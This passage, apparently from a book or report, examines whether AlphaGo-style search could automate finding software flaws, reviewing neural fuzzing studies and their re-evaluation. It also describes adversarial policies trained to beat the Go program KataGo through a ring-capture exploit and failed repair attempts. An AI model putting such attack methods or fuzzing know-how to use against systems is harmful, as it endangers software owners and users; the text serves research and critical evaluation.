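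Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at Black Hat, a large security conference, and report that 62% of respondents believed attackers would use AI within the next 12 months. The figure comes from Cylance's *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017), which covers a survey of 100 attendees that July. In the body of the article, 62% of respondents saw a "high possibility" that hackers *could* use AI offensively. The 2018 report follows Cylance's summary line, which has the firmer wording "will be used".

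Cylance surveyed only a hundred people, so even with a random sample the true figure could easily have been ten points higher or lower, and people who stop to answer questions at a conference are not a random sample of experts. The company also had a commercial interest, since it sold AI-based protection, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosec Pros* noted. The survey shows little more than that the worry was common among security professionals half a year before the 2018 report came out. When Cylance asked respondents about their own organisations, the most common concern, at 39%, was patching and updating operating systems.

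## How AlphaGo searches, and whether finding a flaw is a similar problem

Brundage and colleagues compared a guided fuzzer with AlphaGo. Whether the comparison is sound depends on how AlphaGo searches and which features of Go made that search so strong.

### Too many games to check

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. According to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), a position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves. That makes roughly 250¹⁵⁰ possible games, a number with 360 digits. The same calculation for chess, with 35 moves per position and 80 moves per game, gives a number with 124 digits.

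Bookslip also has too many possible slips for anyone to try them all. A byte, the space that one character takes up, can have 256 values, so there are 256¹⁵⁰ possible slips of 150 bytes, slightly more than the number of Go games. But the similar size is little evidence that a search like AlphaGo's would work on Bookslip. A combination lock also has a great many settings, and practice with the dial doesn't help anyone guess the right one. AlphaGo could cut its search down because Go positions contain clues about who is winning.

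AlphaGo uses two neural networks to read those clues. The *policy network* suggests promising moves, so the search can ignore most of the 250. Silver and colleagues trained it on 30 million positions from an internet Go server to predict the move a strong human had played. On games it had not seen, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. They also built a cruder policy that was right only 24% of the time but picked a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the network.

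The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position, so that the search need not follow every line of play to the end. To train it, the researchers first improved a copy of the policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and then had the improved copy play out millions of games. The value network learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game and labelled with the winner. An earlier attempt with whole games had failed. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share a result, and the network had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. (A network trained on a fuzzer's slips could run into the same trouble, since most of them are slightly altered copies of one another.)

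*Tree search* means looking ahead through sequences of possible choices, which branch like a tree. AlphaGo builds its tree one position at a time. Starting from the current position, it follows the moves that look best so far until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The policy network gives each legal move there a probability. The value network estimates who will win, and the crude, fast policy plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo averages the two results, updates its record of every move that led to that position, and starts again from the current position.

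### The selection rule

At each step down the tree, the program has to choose between a move that has done well so far and one that it has barely tried. It takes the move with the largest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where

- *Q* is the average result of the simulations that have gone through this move, which can be read as an estimated chance of winning;
- *P* is the probability that the policy network gave the move;
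- *N* is the number of visits so far to all the moves from this position together;
- *n* is the number of visits to this move;
- *c* is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has neglected.

Everything after *Q* is a bonus for exploring. It is large for moves to which the policy network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search visits them. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, divided among three moves, so √*N* is 10.

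| Move | *Q* | *P* | *n* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.3 × 10 / 20 = 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × 10 / 2 = 0.50 | 0.90 |

C has the worst average and a low rating from the policy network, but the search tries it next because a single visit is very weak evidence. If C keeps averaging 0.40, the search visits it four times in a row before its bonus shrinks enough for B to overtake it. If the next visit to C returns 0.90 instead, its average rises to 0.65, and the search has found a promising option that the policy network underrated.

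When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which here would be A. A lucky result can distort an average over one visit much more easily than an average over 80.

Using this search, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and, in October 2015, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In that match it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, but it chose them well. Brundage and colleagues were presumably thinking of this when they wrote about "interesting" positions.

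In the 2016 paper, the improved policy network beat the original in over 80% of games, yet the original worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while the improved network concentrated on the single best one. Variety should matter even more in looking for flaws, because the searcher does not know which part of a program contains them.

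### Learning by self-play

The 2016 program started from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules alone. A single network gives both the move probabilities and an estimate of who will win, and its output is random at first.

The program learns by playing against itself, a form of reinforcement learning in which a win or a loss is the only reward. For each move it runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, and this search usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. Afterwards the network learns to match the search's choices and to predict who won. The improved network makes the next round of searches better, which produces better games to learn from.

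AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a larger version for 40 days and tested its network with and without search. The network had an Elo rating of 3,055 by itself and 5,185 when it used search to look ahead. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games, and a lead of more than 2,000 means winning practically every game, so search greatly improved even a well-trained network.

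AlphaZero, a more general version, applied the same procedure to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It trained a separate network for each game.

Self-play also means a program always has an opponent of its own strength, so the difficulty rises as it improves. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) point out in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that a beginner who only faced world champions would never improve. Even when the program plays at random, one side wins every game, so it has something to learn from.

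### What the method needs

Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero started with, which somebody would have to replace before the program could learn another game. The list includes the rules, the scoring, the legal moves in each position and the grid shape of the board. Together with the training figures, it suggests four conditions:

1. Exact rules. The program can work out precisely what position follows from any move.
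2. Cheap simulation. It can try thousands of moves a second without touching the real game.
3. A clear result. Every game ends, and a simple calculation shows who won.
4. Endless practice. It can play millions of games under the same rules and learn from each.

Even in Go, the winner isn't always clear from the final position. Human players often stop before settling every boundary and agree on who owns what. A computer can't do this, so AlphaGo Zero trained with stricter scoring rules that give a result for any final position.

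### Treating a program as a game

Bookslip can be treated as a game in which a move is a change to the slip, the position is the state Bookslip reaches when it runs on the slip, and a crash is a win. The tester gets exact rules by running Bookslip and seeing what it does. Deciding which moves to allow is harder. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, plus passing. Changing one byte of a 150-byte slip to another value already gives 38,250 moves, and a fuzzer can also lengthen slips or join them together. Böttinger and colleagues limited their fuzzer to a small set of kinds of change, which keeps the choice manageable but rules out some moves.

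Simulation is also fast, which creates a difficulty that Go did not have. Consulting a network takes time that the fuzzer could spend running more tests. If Bookslip handles a slip in one millisecond and the network takes three, as AlphaGo's policy network did on 2016 hardware, then each guided test takes as long as four unguided ones. The guidance is worthwhile only if it makes a test at least four times as likely to reach something new. That figure rises to 31 for a program that needs a tenth of a millisecond per test, while for one that needs a second, the network's three milliseconds hardly matter.

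Good design can reduce the time spent running the network. AlphaGo runs its policy network once for each new position and stores the output. A fuzzer could similarly run a network once for each input it keeps, then use the output to guide tests of a thousand altered copies of that input. The network would then add an average of only 3 microseconds per test, though its guidance would be less specific.

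A crash is a clear result that can be detected without a person watching. But memory errors often don't crash a program, according to the University of Virginia's software testing slides, *greybox fuzzing / static analysis / taint tracking*. Bookslip, for example, keeps running normally when given the most harmful title, the one with the right ending. A tester can make such errors visible by adding checks that raise an alarm whenever a program writes outside its allotted memory.

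The slides also mention that security bugs need "unrealistic" inputs, such as a name of more than 8,000 characters. That makes one of AlphaGo's shortcuts less useful. Its policy network was first trained to imitate strong human players, because good moves resemble expert moves. A network trained to imitate ordinary users' inputs would learn that names are short, and would steer the fuzzer away from the long name that triggers the bug.

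Flaws in a program's design, like Bookslip's privacy flaw, set off no such alarm. To catch one automatically, a tester needs an independent way to know the right behaviour. Newer slides from the University of Virginia describe one such way for compilers, which translate source code into a form that computers run. Several compilers do the same job for the language C, so researchers tested them against each other. They found 79 bugs in one compiler and 209 in another, and about a third of these made the compiler produce wrong code. Nobody has written a second Bookslip to compare with the first, so a person or a general-purpose model (a large AI model trained on broad data) has to read it to find the privacy flaw.

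The comparison is weakest on endless practice. A fuzzer can run indefinitely, but most of its runs find nothing. The 235 bugs that Böhme and colleagues found took more than twelve years of machine time. AlphaGo Zero got 4.9 million results in three days, and each showed which side had played better. Fuzzing also has no opponent of equal strength, because Bookslip does not start out easy to crash and become harder as the fuzzer improves.

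So the fuzzer's network has to learn from something more frequent than crashes. Böttinger and colleagues rewarded theirs for reaching new code, following a long path through the program, or making the program run for a long time, all of which are stand-ins for finding a flaw. AlphaGo's value network also only estimated who would win, but it learned from the actual results of games. A network rewarded for reaching new code can help find flaws only as much as reaching new code does.

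Each program is also like a new game with its own rules. The 4.9 million games all had the same rules, but what a network learns from Bookslip may be useless for Wireshark, and the next update of Bookslip can make some of it out of date. AlphaZero was trained separately for chess and shogi, which suggests that much of what it learned applied to only one set of rules. But programs have more in common than Go and chess do, because programmers make the same mistakes in every kind of software. The 2018 report's other idea, a system that learns from past vulnerabilities, relies on these shared mistakes, but little of that idea comes from AlphaGo.

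The selection rule would also need to change. *Q* is an average, which suits Go because a move that usually leads to a loss is a bad move. But suppose one branch of Bookslip's behaviour is harmless for 999,999 slips and crashes on the millionth. Its average is close to zero, so a search guided by averages would stop exploring the branch the tester wants.

But a flaw-finder has an easier task than AlphaGo in that most of its attempts can fail. A Go player can lose the game through a single mistake, while a fuzzer that is wrong 999 times out of 1,000 loses only time, because one success is enough. Guidance much worse than AlphaGo's could therefore still be useful.

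### Guessing four bytes

*Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a chapter of university course notes, uses a simple example to show how much guidance can help. A small program fails on only one input, the four characters "bad!". Four bytes can take 256⁴ values, as many as Bookslip's check number, so guessing at random takes about 4.3 billion tries on average. If the program compares all four characters with "bad!" in a single step, the right input takes one path through the program and every wrong input takes the other, so there is no sign that "bad?" is closer than "zzzz".

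Now suppose the program compares one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. An input that starts with "b" makes it go on to the second comparison, which is code that had not run before. The fuzzer notices the new coverage, keeps the "b" and works on the next character. Each character takes 256 tries on average, so all four take about 1,024. At a thousand guesses a second, the fuzzer finishes in about a second instead of 50 days. (If it also picks at random which of the four characters to change, the average rises to 4,096, or about four seconds.)

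This is like the difference between a combination lock that gives no feedback and one that clicks at each correct digit. The feedback makes the search about four million times shorter, and the advantage grows with length because each extra byte multiplies the blind search by 256 but adds only 256 tries to the guided one.

Real programs contain both kinds of lock. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020), a study of better feedback for fuzzers, gives checksums as a common example of the silent kind. A checksum is a number calculated from the rest of a file to reveal damage. If a fuzzer changes anything in the file, the checksum no longer matches, and the program rejects the file before running the code the fuzzer is meant to test.

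Testers have found ways to get feedback from checks that normally don't show when a guess is partly right. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on using fuzzing to find backdoors such as a secret password hidden in a program, explains that testers can split a comparison of several bytes into single-byte comparisons, which fuzzers get through much more efficiently.

None of this requires a neural network. The huge saving comes from better feedback, and a network can't make up for feedback that doesn't exist. A network trained on many programs might guess "bad!" sooner than chance would, because programmers like to use words, but it would have no such advantage with a check number picked at random. The case therefore supports the 2018 report's claim that guidance can make a search vastly more productive. But ordinary fuzzers already had a good part of that gain, so a network should be compared with them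 rather than with blind guessing.

### Searching for weaknesses in KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used AlphaGo's method to look for weaknesses in a Go program, rather than in ordinary software. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained a program, the *adversary*, to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses moves by tree search, much as AlphaGo Zero does.

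The adversary learned in nearly the same way, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. When its search looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's replies, so it planned against this particular opponent rather than against good play in general.

Gleave and colleagues report that the adversary beat a version of KataGo in 94 of 100 games after training with 8% of the computing power used to train that version. KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move in those games, which they estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players. After further training brought the adversary's total to 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won 95.7% of 1,052 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

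Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo's network wrongly rates as safe, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stays above 99% until one move before the ring is captured. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

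The adversary's first, less impressive attack was to secure one corner, leave a few stones in KataGo's territory and pass. KataGo passed too, ending the game, and the adversary won under the strict scoring rules because of those few stones. Human players would have awarded the game to KataGo. The attack exploited a difference between the scoring rules and what people mean by winning, and some Go players doubted that it showed a real weakness. A flaw-finder rewarded by a bug oracle could go wrong in the same way, by producing whatever the oracle counts as a bug, even if it doesn't matter in practice.

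### Why KataGo suited the method

KataGo met all four conditions. The rules were exact, every game had a winner, and the researchers could run KataGo as often as they liked. They also solved the problem of rare success, which is hard to solve in software. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full KataGo and learn very little. But KataGo's developers had published versions from throughout its training, so the researchers started the adversary against an early, weak version and moved it to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. Then they gradually increased the amount of look-ahead KataGo could use. The adversary could learn even from lost games, because its network also had to predict details such as which player would own each point of the board.

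Bookslip has no such series of weaker versions. An older release may have different flaws, but there is no reason they would be easier to find. A slip that Bookslip rejects at once also gives a fuzzer almost no information about the slips it would accept.

That 8% was still a lot of computation. KataGo's training had taken at least 15,881 days of work for one graphics processor of a type common in research, so the adversary that won 94 games in 100 needed about 1,200 such days, or more than three years. The researchers used many processors at once. This training produced an attack on one opponent. Without further training, the stronger adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. If each piece of software likewise requires separate training, someone searching for flaws this way might need a similar amount of computation each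 time.

People were much better than the adversary at using the trick against other Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games, then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online and also beat Leela Zero. The search took a lot of computation but was needed only once, after which a person could use its result against other programs.

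It is also unclear how much of the adversary's success came from looking ahead. It did best when it examined between 128 and 600 positions per move, and examining more did not help. Learning which kinds of position KataGo misjudged seems to have mattered more than deep calculation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the tree search in this work as computationally demanding and presents a faster way to find weaknesses in game-playing programs that needs no training.

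### Attempts to repair it

The developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions where the ring trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against one of the new versions. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

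*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of defence, and new adversaries beat all of them. Against KataGo's network from December 2023, which had gone through at least twice as much of this special training, an adversary won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the work, adds that the adversary's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536, so the training had made the attack harder. Another adversary exploited a new weakness that involved no ring. KataGo would give away two stones for no reason, and the rules then forbade it to recapture.

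For another defence, the researchers alternated between attacking KataGo and repairing it for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a newly trained adversary won 81% of games against it when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended version. Its win rate fell to 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, but the adversary from the last round still won 42% of games at 65,536.

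The remaining defence used a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was causing the misjudgment of rings. An adversary still won 78% of games against the new type, again by using a ring, so the usual type was not the cause, or at least not the only one.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. But each repair worked only for the rings KataGo had seen. KataGo didn't learn the general idea of a ring, which a human beginner grasps after one explanation.

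This part of the KataGo story applies only loosely to software. KataGo's weakness is spread through millions of learned numbers, and no programmer can point to the one that is wrong, whereas the flaw in Bookslip is a missing line of code. Once the volunteers add the length check in the right place, no amount of further training will get a 41-character title past it, although the same check may be missing elsewhere in the program.

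## Experiments with game-style search in bug-finding

The 2018 argument depends on neural networks making the search for flaws much more productive. Since 2017, several groups have tested this by running fuzzers guided by neural networks and ordinary fuzzers on the same programs. Their early papers report gains, some of them large, but in the biggest re-test, in 2023, the ordinary fuzzers almost always performed better.

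### Learning where to change a file

The Microsoft project that Brundage and colleagues cited started from the observation that most of a fuzzer's changes are wasted. Changing a byte in the middle of a picture usually makes the program run the same code on a slightly different colour. A change to the header, which describes how to read the rest of the file, is much more likely to make the program run new code. In *Not all bytes are equal*, Rajpal, Blum and Singh (2017) asked whether a neural network could learn which bytes are worth changing from the past results of AFL, a free fuzzer that many later studies also used as a baseline.

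They ran AFL for 24 hours on each of four programs and recorded which changes to an input file made the program run code that the original file did not reach. They then trained a neural network for 12 hours to mark the promising positions in a file. If AFL generated a change that touched none of those positions, the system discarded it without running the program.

The four programs read executable files, PNG images, XML documents and PDF documents. In a 24-hour comparison with plain AFL, the guided version raised coverage from 12.2% to as much as 13.5% for executable files and from 2.2% to 2.4% for PNG. For XML, coverage stayed at about 2.1%. For PDF, nine of the twelve networks tested did worse than plain AFL. Rajpal and colleagues suspected that the PDF files were too big, since the network could take several seconds to mark one.

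The crash results were more impressive. Guided AFL found more than 20 distinct crashes in the program for executable files, where plain AFL found none, and about 110 in the XML program, where plain AFL found about 80. Neither found any in the other two programs. But the comparison did not count guided AFL's 36 hours of preparation, and plain AFL might have found some of those crashes with the same extra time. The researchers also compared twelve networks with one baseline, so luck probably explains part of the best network's result. Microsoft's announcement claimed significant improvements for all four formats, but it also reported that plain AFL had done better on PDF.

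Earlier that year, Godefroid, Peleg and Singh (2017), in *Learn&Fuzz*, had trained a network on sample PDF files to generate new ones. They found that learning conflicts with fuzzing, because a network that has learned the format well generates files that the program handles without trouble, while a fuzzer needs files that are slightly wrong. Marking positions avoids much of this conflict because the network only selects where to make a change, and AFL still selects the change itself.

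### Games of one move

Rajpal and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as a next step, so that the network could keep learning while the fuzzer ran. Two months later, Böttinger and colleagues published a fuzzer that did this. Singh worked on both projects.

In this version of the game, the position is a stretch of 32 bytes from the file. Each move is a type of change, such as flipping random bits, inserting a word from a list, or shuffling, copying or deleting the stretch. The program then runs on the altered file, and the system calculates a reward from what happened. The network learns to predict the reward for each type of change and usually picks the one with the highest prediction.

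This is less like Go than it sounds, because the system restored the original file after every change, so each game lasted one move and there was nothing to look ahead to. The researchers also had to simplify the reward for coverage. When they rewarded only code that no earlier run had reached, the network did no better than random choice. It improved only when they rewarded all the code in a run, old or new. So it learned to make the program run a lot of code each time rather than to reach new code.

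The published results come from one program, a PDF-to-text converter, and one starting file. The baseline was the same system choosing its changes at random. After 1,000 rounds of training, the learned choices earned 7.75% more reward for code reached, or 7% more for running time. Rewarding both together gave an 11.3% improvement in running time. On a part of the file the network had not trained on, the improvement was 4.7%. These are all gains in the quantity the network was trained to increase, and the paper does not report any bugs. Böttinger and colleagues called the evidence preliminary.

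Drozd and Wagner (2018) objected in *FuzzerGym* that this approach already had trouble scaling to realistic conditions, and that it was unfair to give both fuzzers the same number of actions instead of the same amount of time. A network takes milliseconds to choose an action, while a test may take microseconds. In one session, their fuzzer ran a PNG library more than 112,000 times a second for several minutes, so waiting even one millisecond for the network's choice before each test would have made it over a hundred times slower.

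Their own fuzzer therefore doesn't wait for the network. It cycles through a list of recently recommended kinds of change while the network replaces items on the list as fast as it can. They took the idea from Atari-playing programs that choose a new action only every few frames.

The network trained for about eight hours on a single function that decodes JPEG images. Drozd and Wagner then compared the guided fuzzer with libFuzzer, the widely used fuzzer it was built on, running each 25 times for 24 hours on five programs. On average, guidance increased the number of lines of code covered by 8 to 9% in two image libraries, 3% in a text-search library and 13% in the database SQLite. It made almost no difference in an encryption library.

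The SQLite result depends heavily on two guided runs, which reached 1,735 and 2,209 lines. The other 23 averaged about 883, only 3% above libFuzzer's average of 858. None of libFuzzer's 47 runs got past 905 lines. But if the two fuzzers had been equally likely to produce such high counts, there would still have been about a 12% chance that both came from guided runs.

It is more encouraging that a network trained only on JPEG decoding helped at all with a database and a text-search library. AlphaZero needed separate training for each game, but this network learned which kinds of change tend to work, and those may be similar in many programs. Drozd and Wagner measured only coverage, so it is unclear whether the network helps find flaws. They compared coverage to reaching a dragon's lair, and an input can reach flawed code without triggering the flaw.

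### A smooth copy of the program

She, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *NEUZZ*, made much larger claims for a different use of networks. A program's behavior changes in jumps. Bookslip rejects a nearly correct check number just as it rejects any other wrong one, so a search can't tell when it is getting closer. NEUZZ trains a network to predict which branches of a program an input would reach. Because the network's predictions change gradually with the input, NEUZZ can calculate which bytes would do most to make a particular branch more likely. It then tries values for those bytes on the real program.

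AFL ran for an hour on each of ten programs to supply NEUZZ's training data. NEUZZ and five other fuzzers then had 24 hours each. NEUZZ found 60 bugs, while AFL came second with 29. Dongdong She and colleagues also reported that NEUZZ achieved three times as much coverage as the other fuzzers.

That figure counts only the branches that each fuzzer added after the first hour. In the program for executable files, NEUZZ added 4,942 branches, more than six times the 746 that AFL added. But both started from the 4,490 that AFL had already reached, so the totals were 9,432 and 5,236. By that measure NEUZZ covered 1.8 times as many branches, which is still a big lead if the result holds up.

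She and colleagues also compared NEUZZ with the Microsoft method on four programs, allowing each a million altered inputs. NEUZZ reached between 3.7 and 8.4 times as many new branches as the Microsoft method. The Microsoft method reached about twice as many as plain AFL for XML and PDF, almost the same number for executable files, and fewer for JPEG. The researchers' explanation is that the Microsoft filter rejects about half of AFL's altered inputs, so a million filtered inputs are equivalent to about two million unfiltered ones. Such a filter saves time, but it can't help reach code guarded by a condition that none of AFL's inputs meet.

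In another test, on four programs with flaws planted behind four-byte checks, NEUZZ found every listed flaw in three programs and 1,582 of 2,136 in the fourth, where the best rival found 1,541. Much of this success came from better feedback, because the researchers had split each check into single-byte comparisons, as in the "bad!" example. The network only had to find where in the file the checked bytes began, and matching them then took at most 1,024 tries.

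Nguyen, Pham and Sun (2023), in *Finch*, criticised tools like NEUZZ for assuming that they can identify the important bytes once and for all. Different branches depend on different bytes. In Bookslip, the check number decides whether a slip gets into the other-libraries part, and after that the length of the title is what matters. (Nguyen and colleagues were presenting a rival fuzzer, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses.)

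### Tree search without a network

Two later tools used AlphaGo's kind of tree search without a neural network. In *LEGION*, Liu, Ernst and colleagues (2020) asked when a tester should solve a program's conditions exactly, which is slow, and when guessing is better. Legion's tree consists of the decisions the program makes as it runs. For each decision point, Legion records how often inputs that passed through it found new paths. It chooses where to search next with a rule like AlphaGo's, but without the policy network's probabilities. It then solves the conditions for reaching the chosen point and makes altered copies of the solution, most of which also reach that point.

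Liu and colleagues ran Legion for 15 minutes on each of 2,531 programs in a public collection and compared its coverage with the results of eight tools from a 2020 competition. Legion achieved at least 90% of the best score in five of the 11 suites they counted, but ranked sixth of the nine tools overall. The comparison slightly favored Legion, because they had kept improving it after the competition.

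The selection rule itself contributed little. On one suite of 81 programs, Legion scored 48.9 with the rule and 48.2 when it chose at random. It scored about 54 when the researchers cut the bonus for exploring to almost nothing, but across all the suites that change improved the score by only about 1%.

Legion did worst on 19 programs full of exact checks, like the one on Bookslip's check number, scoring 6.7 against 13.9 for the best tools. Over 99% of the altered copies followed the intended path, but none reached a new one. Liu and colleagues concluded that this kind of search is less suitable where rewards are rare, which is a serious drawback for finding flaws. When a program mixed exact checks with looser ones, such as a number that only had to fall within a range, Legion kept up with the leading tools.

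*Evolutionary Mutation-based Fuzzing as Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) arranges a fuzzer's inputs in a tree. When the fuzzer alters an input and keeps the result, the new input becomes a child of the old one. To choose which input to alter next, the fuzzer moves down the tree, favouring branches that have reached code the others haven't and branches it has rarely explored.

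They added this search to AFL and ran both versions ten times for 24 hours on each program. On 188 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, the version with tree search found 87 bugs and plain AFL found 83. On 18 real programs, the version with tree search found 53 bugs and plain AFL found 35, though seven of the extra bugs came from a single program. The improvement in coverage was statistically significant in only seven of the 18 programs. When they added tree search to AFL++, a newer and better version of AFL, the bug count rose from 84 to 88 on the Cyber Grand Challenge programs and from 44 to 59 on the real ones. In a further test on 12 programs, they found three previously unreported vulnerabilities.

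This is the best evidence for game-style search in fuzzing, because Zhao and colleagues counted bugs as well as coverage, repeated every run, and got gains with two different baseline fuzzers. The search also takes little extra computation, since the fuzzer already has the information needed to build the tree. With search, the fuzzer ran as many tests per second as plain AFL++ on most programs. But the gain was about 5% on the Cyber Grand Challenge programs and between a third and a half on the real ones, far less than search added to AlphaGo Zero.

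### The 2023 re-evaluation

In *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) tested NEUZZ and a successor, PreFuzz, against three fuzzers without neural networks. They also built Neuzz++, an improved version of NEUZZ that runs as part of AFL++. They ran each of the six fuzzers 30 times on each of 23 programs, for 24 hours per run. The experiment took more than 11 years of CPU time and 5.5 years of GPU time.

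The original claims did not hold. Plain AFL covered more code than NEUZZ in 20 of the 23 programs and more than PreFuzz in 18, although both had been designed to improve on AFL. AFL++ came first in ten programs and HavocMAB in eight. HavocMAB uses a very simple form of learning, tracking which kinds of change have worked and picking them more often. Neuzz++ did better than NEUZZ and PreFuzz in 21 programs but usually did worse than AFL++.

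The results for crashes were similar. At least one fuzzer caused crashes in 12 of the programs:

| Fuzzer | Neural network | Programs with crashes (of 12) | Distinct crash records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | No | 6 | 274 |
| AFL++ | No | 12 | 7,329 |
| HavocMAB | No | 10 | 1,375 |
| NEUZZ | Yes | 4 | 96 |
| PreFuzz | Yes | 4 | 92 |
| Neuzz++ | Yes | 10 | 2,756 |

The last column greatly exaggerates the number of bugs, since one bug can produce many different records, and over half of AFL++'s records came from one program. The number of programs with crashes is safer to compare. AFL++ did better without the network than with it on both measures.

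Nicolae and colleagues traced the failure partly to the training data. NEUZZ's network learns only about branches that at least one input has already reached. If no slip has ever reached Bookslip's other-libraries part, the network has no output for that part, so NEUZZ cannot target it. NEUZZ therefore finds new code largely by accident. PreFuzz partly fixes this by including branches next to the ones already reached.

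The network's predictions were also poor, although She and colleagues had reported an accuracy of about 95%. Most inputs miss most branches, so "not reached" is nearly always the right answer. In one of the 23 programs, an average input reached 4.3% of the branches in the data, so always predicting "not reached" would be right 95.7% of the time. The trained network was right 96% of the time. When it predicted that an input would reach a branch, it was right only about 4% of the time. For a PNG library, it predicted almost the same coverage for every input.

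Neuzz++ rarely found code that the other fuzzers missed, though doing so could have made it worth running despite its weak performance. In 16 of the 23 programs, it added less than 0.5% to the code that AFL++ had reached, and in eight of those it added nothing. The most it added was about 8%, in a library for handling colours.

NEUZZ's developers rejected these findings. In a 2024 comment, they blamed faults in the re-evaluation's software and data collection, and reported that NEUZZ beat AFL again after they fixed those faults. They could be right, because Nicolae and colleagues had to update the old code to run it on current systems. If so, the table's figures for NEUZZ are too low. But beating AFL would no longer be enough to show that neural networks help, because AFL++ is much stronger and also free.

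### How comparisons between fuzzers mislead

According to Nicolae and colleagues, earlier studies of NEUZZ-type tools slowed every fuzzer by restarting the program for each test and passing it the input as a file. Professional testers keep the program running between tests, which can allow two to 20 times as many tests per second.

Restarting the program for every test slows the fastest fuzzers most. Suppose an ordinary fuzzer needs 0.1 milliseconds to test a slip and a guided one needs 1 millisecond because of its network, making the ordinary fuzzer ten times as fast. If restarting Bookslip adds 1 millisecond to every test, they need 1.1 and 2 milliseconds, and the ordinary fuzzer is less than twice as fast. When Nicolae and colleagues used restarts on four programs, AFL++ lost between 56% and 84% of its coverage, while NEUZZ lost less than 10% on three of the programs and 44% on the other.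 They still could not reproduce NEUZZ's reported lead over AFL, so the restarts cannot fully explain it.

Time budgets can be unequal in less obvious ways. The Microsoft contest left out preparation time, while Böttinger and colleagues counted actions, which leaves out the time the network takes to choose them. Guided fuzzers may also get extra hardware. In the 2023 re-evaluation, each run with a network had a graphics processor and the ordinary fuzzers did not, but the ordinary fuzzers still performed better.

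Many of the studies also tested few programs. If two fuzzers were equally good and each had a 50% chance of winning on any program, one particular fuzzer would still win on at least four out of five programs 19% of the time. Results can also vary a lot between runs. For one font library, PreFuzz's coverage averaged 1,650 branches over 30 runs with a standard deviation of 893, so researchers could have learned very little from a single run. Nicolae and colleagues recommend doing 30 runs per program, comparing against up-to-date rivals in their fastest configuration, and checking separately whether the network has learned anything.

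Measuring coverage especially favors a fuzzer whose network was trained to increase it. Madadi and colleagues found that bug counts are noisy, so counting bugs instead doesn't solve the problem. A result is more convincing when both measures agree across many programs, as they did in the 2023 re-evaluation.

Nicolae and colleagues left open whether networks like NEUZZ's could improve fuzzing, but noted that fuzzers guided by machine learning were not widely used. HavocMAB and the tree search of Zhao and colleagues guided fuzzers well with simple record-keeping that hardly slows them down. This fits the earlier arithmetic about the time it takes to consult a network. These results also suggest that criminals who copied the "neural fuzzing" of the WannaLaugh story in 2023 would have found fewer flaws than with AFL++, which anyone could download.

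## What automated hacking needs beyond finding a flaw

AFL++ gives a criminal a folder of inputs that crash programs, but an attack like WannaLaugh takes several other abilities as well.

### Six abilities

*Automated hacking* means carrying out some or all stages of an intrusion by machine, with choices adapted to the target. Any intruder, human or machine, draws on roughly six abilities:

1. Finding a flaw.
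2. Judging whether the flaw matters.
3. Turning it into a working exploit.
4. Choosing targets.
5. Linking steps across a network, from the first computer entered to the one that holds what the intruder wants.
6. Adapting when something fails.

(Brundage and colleagues also mention avoiding detection. That matters only if somebody is watching, and in most tests so far nobody was.)

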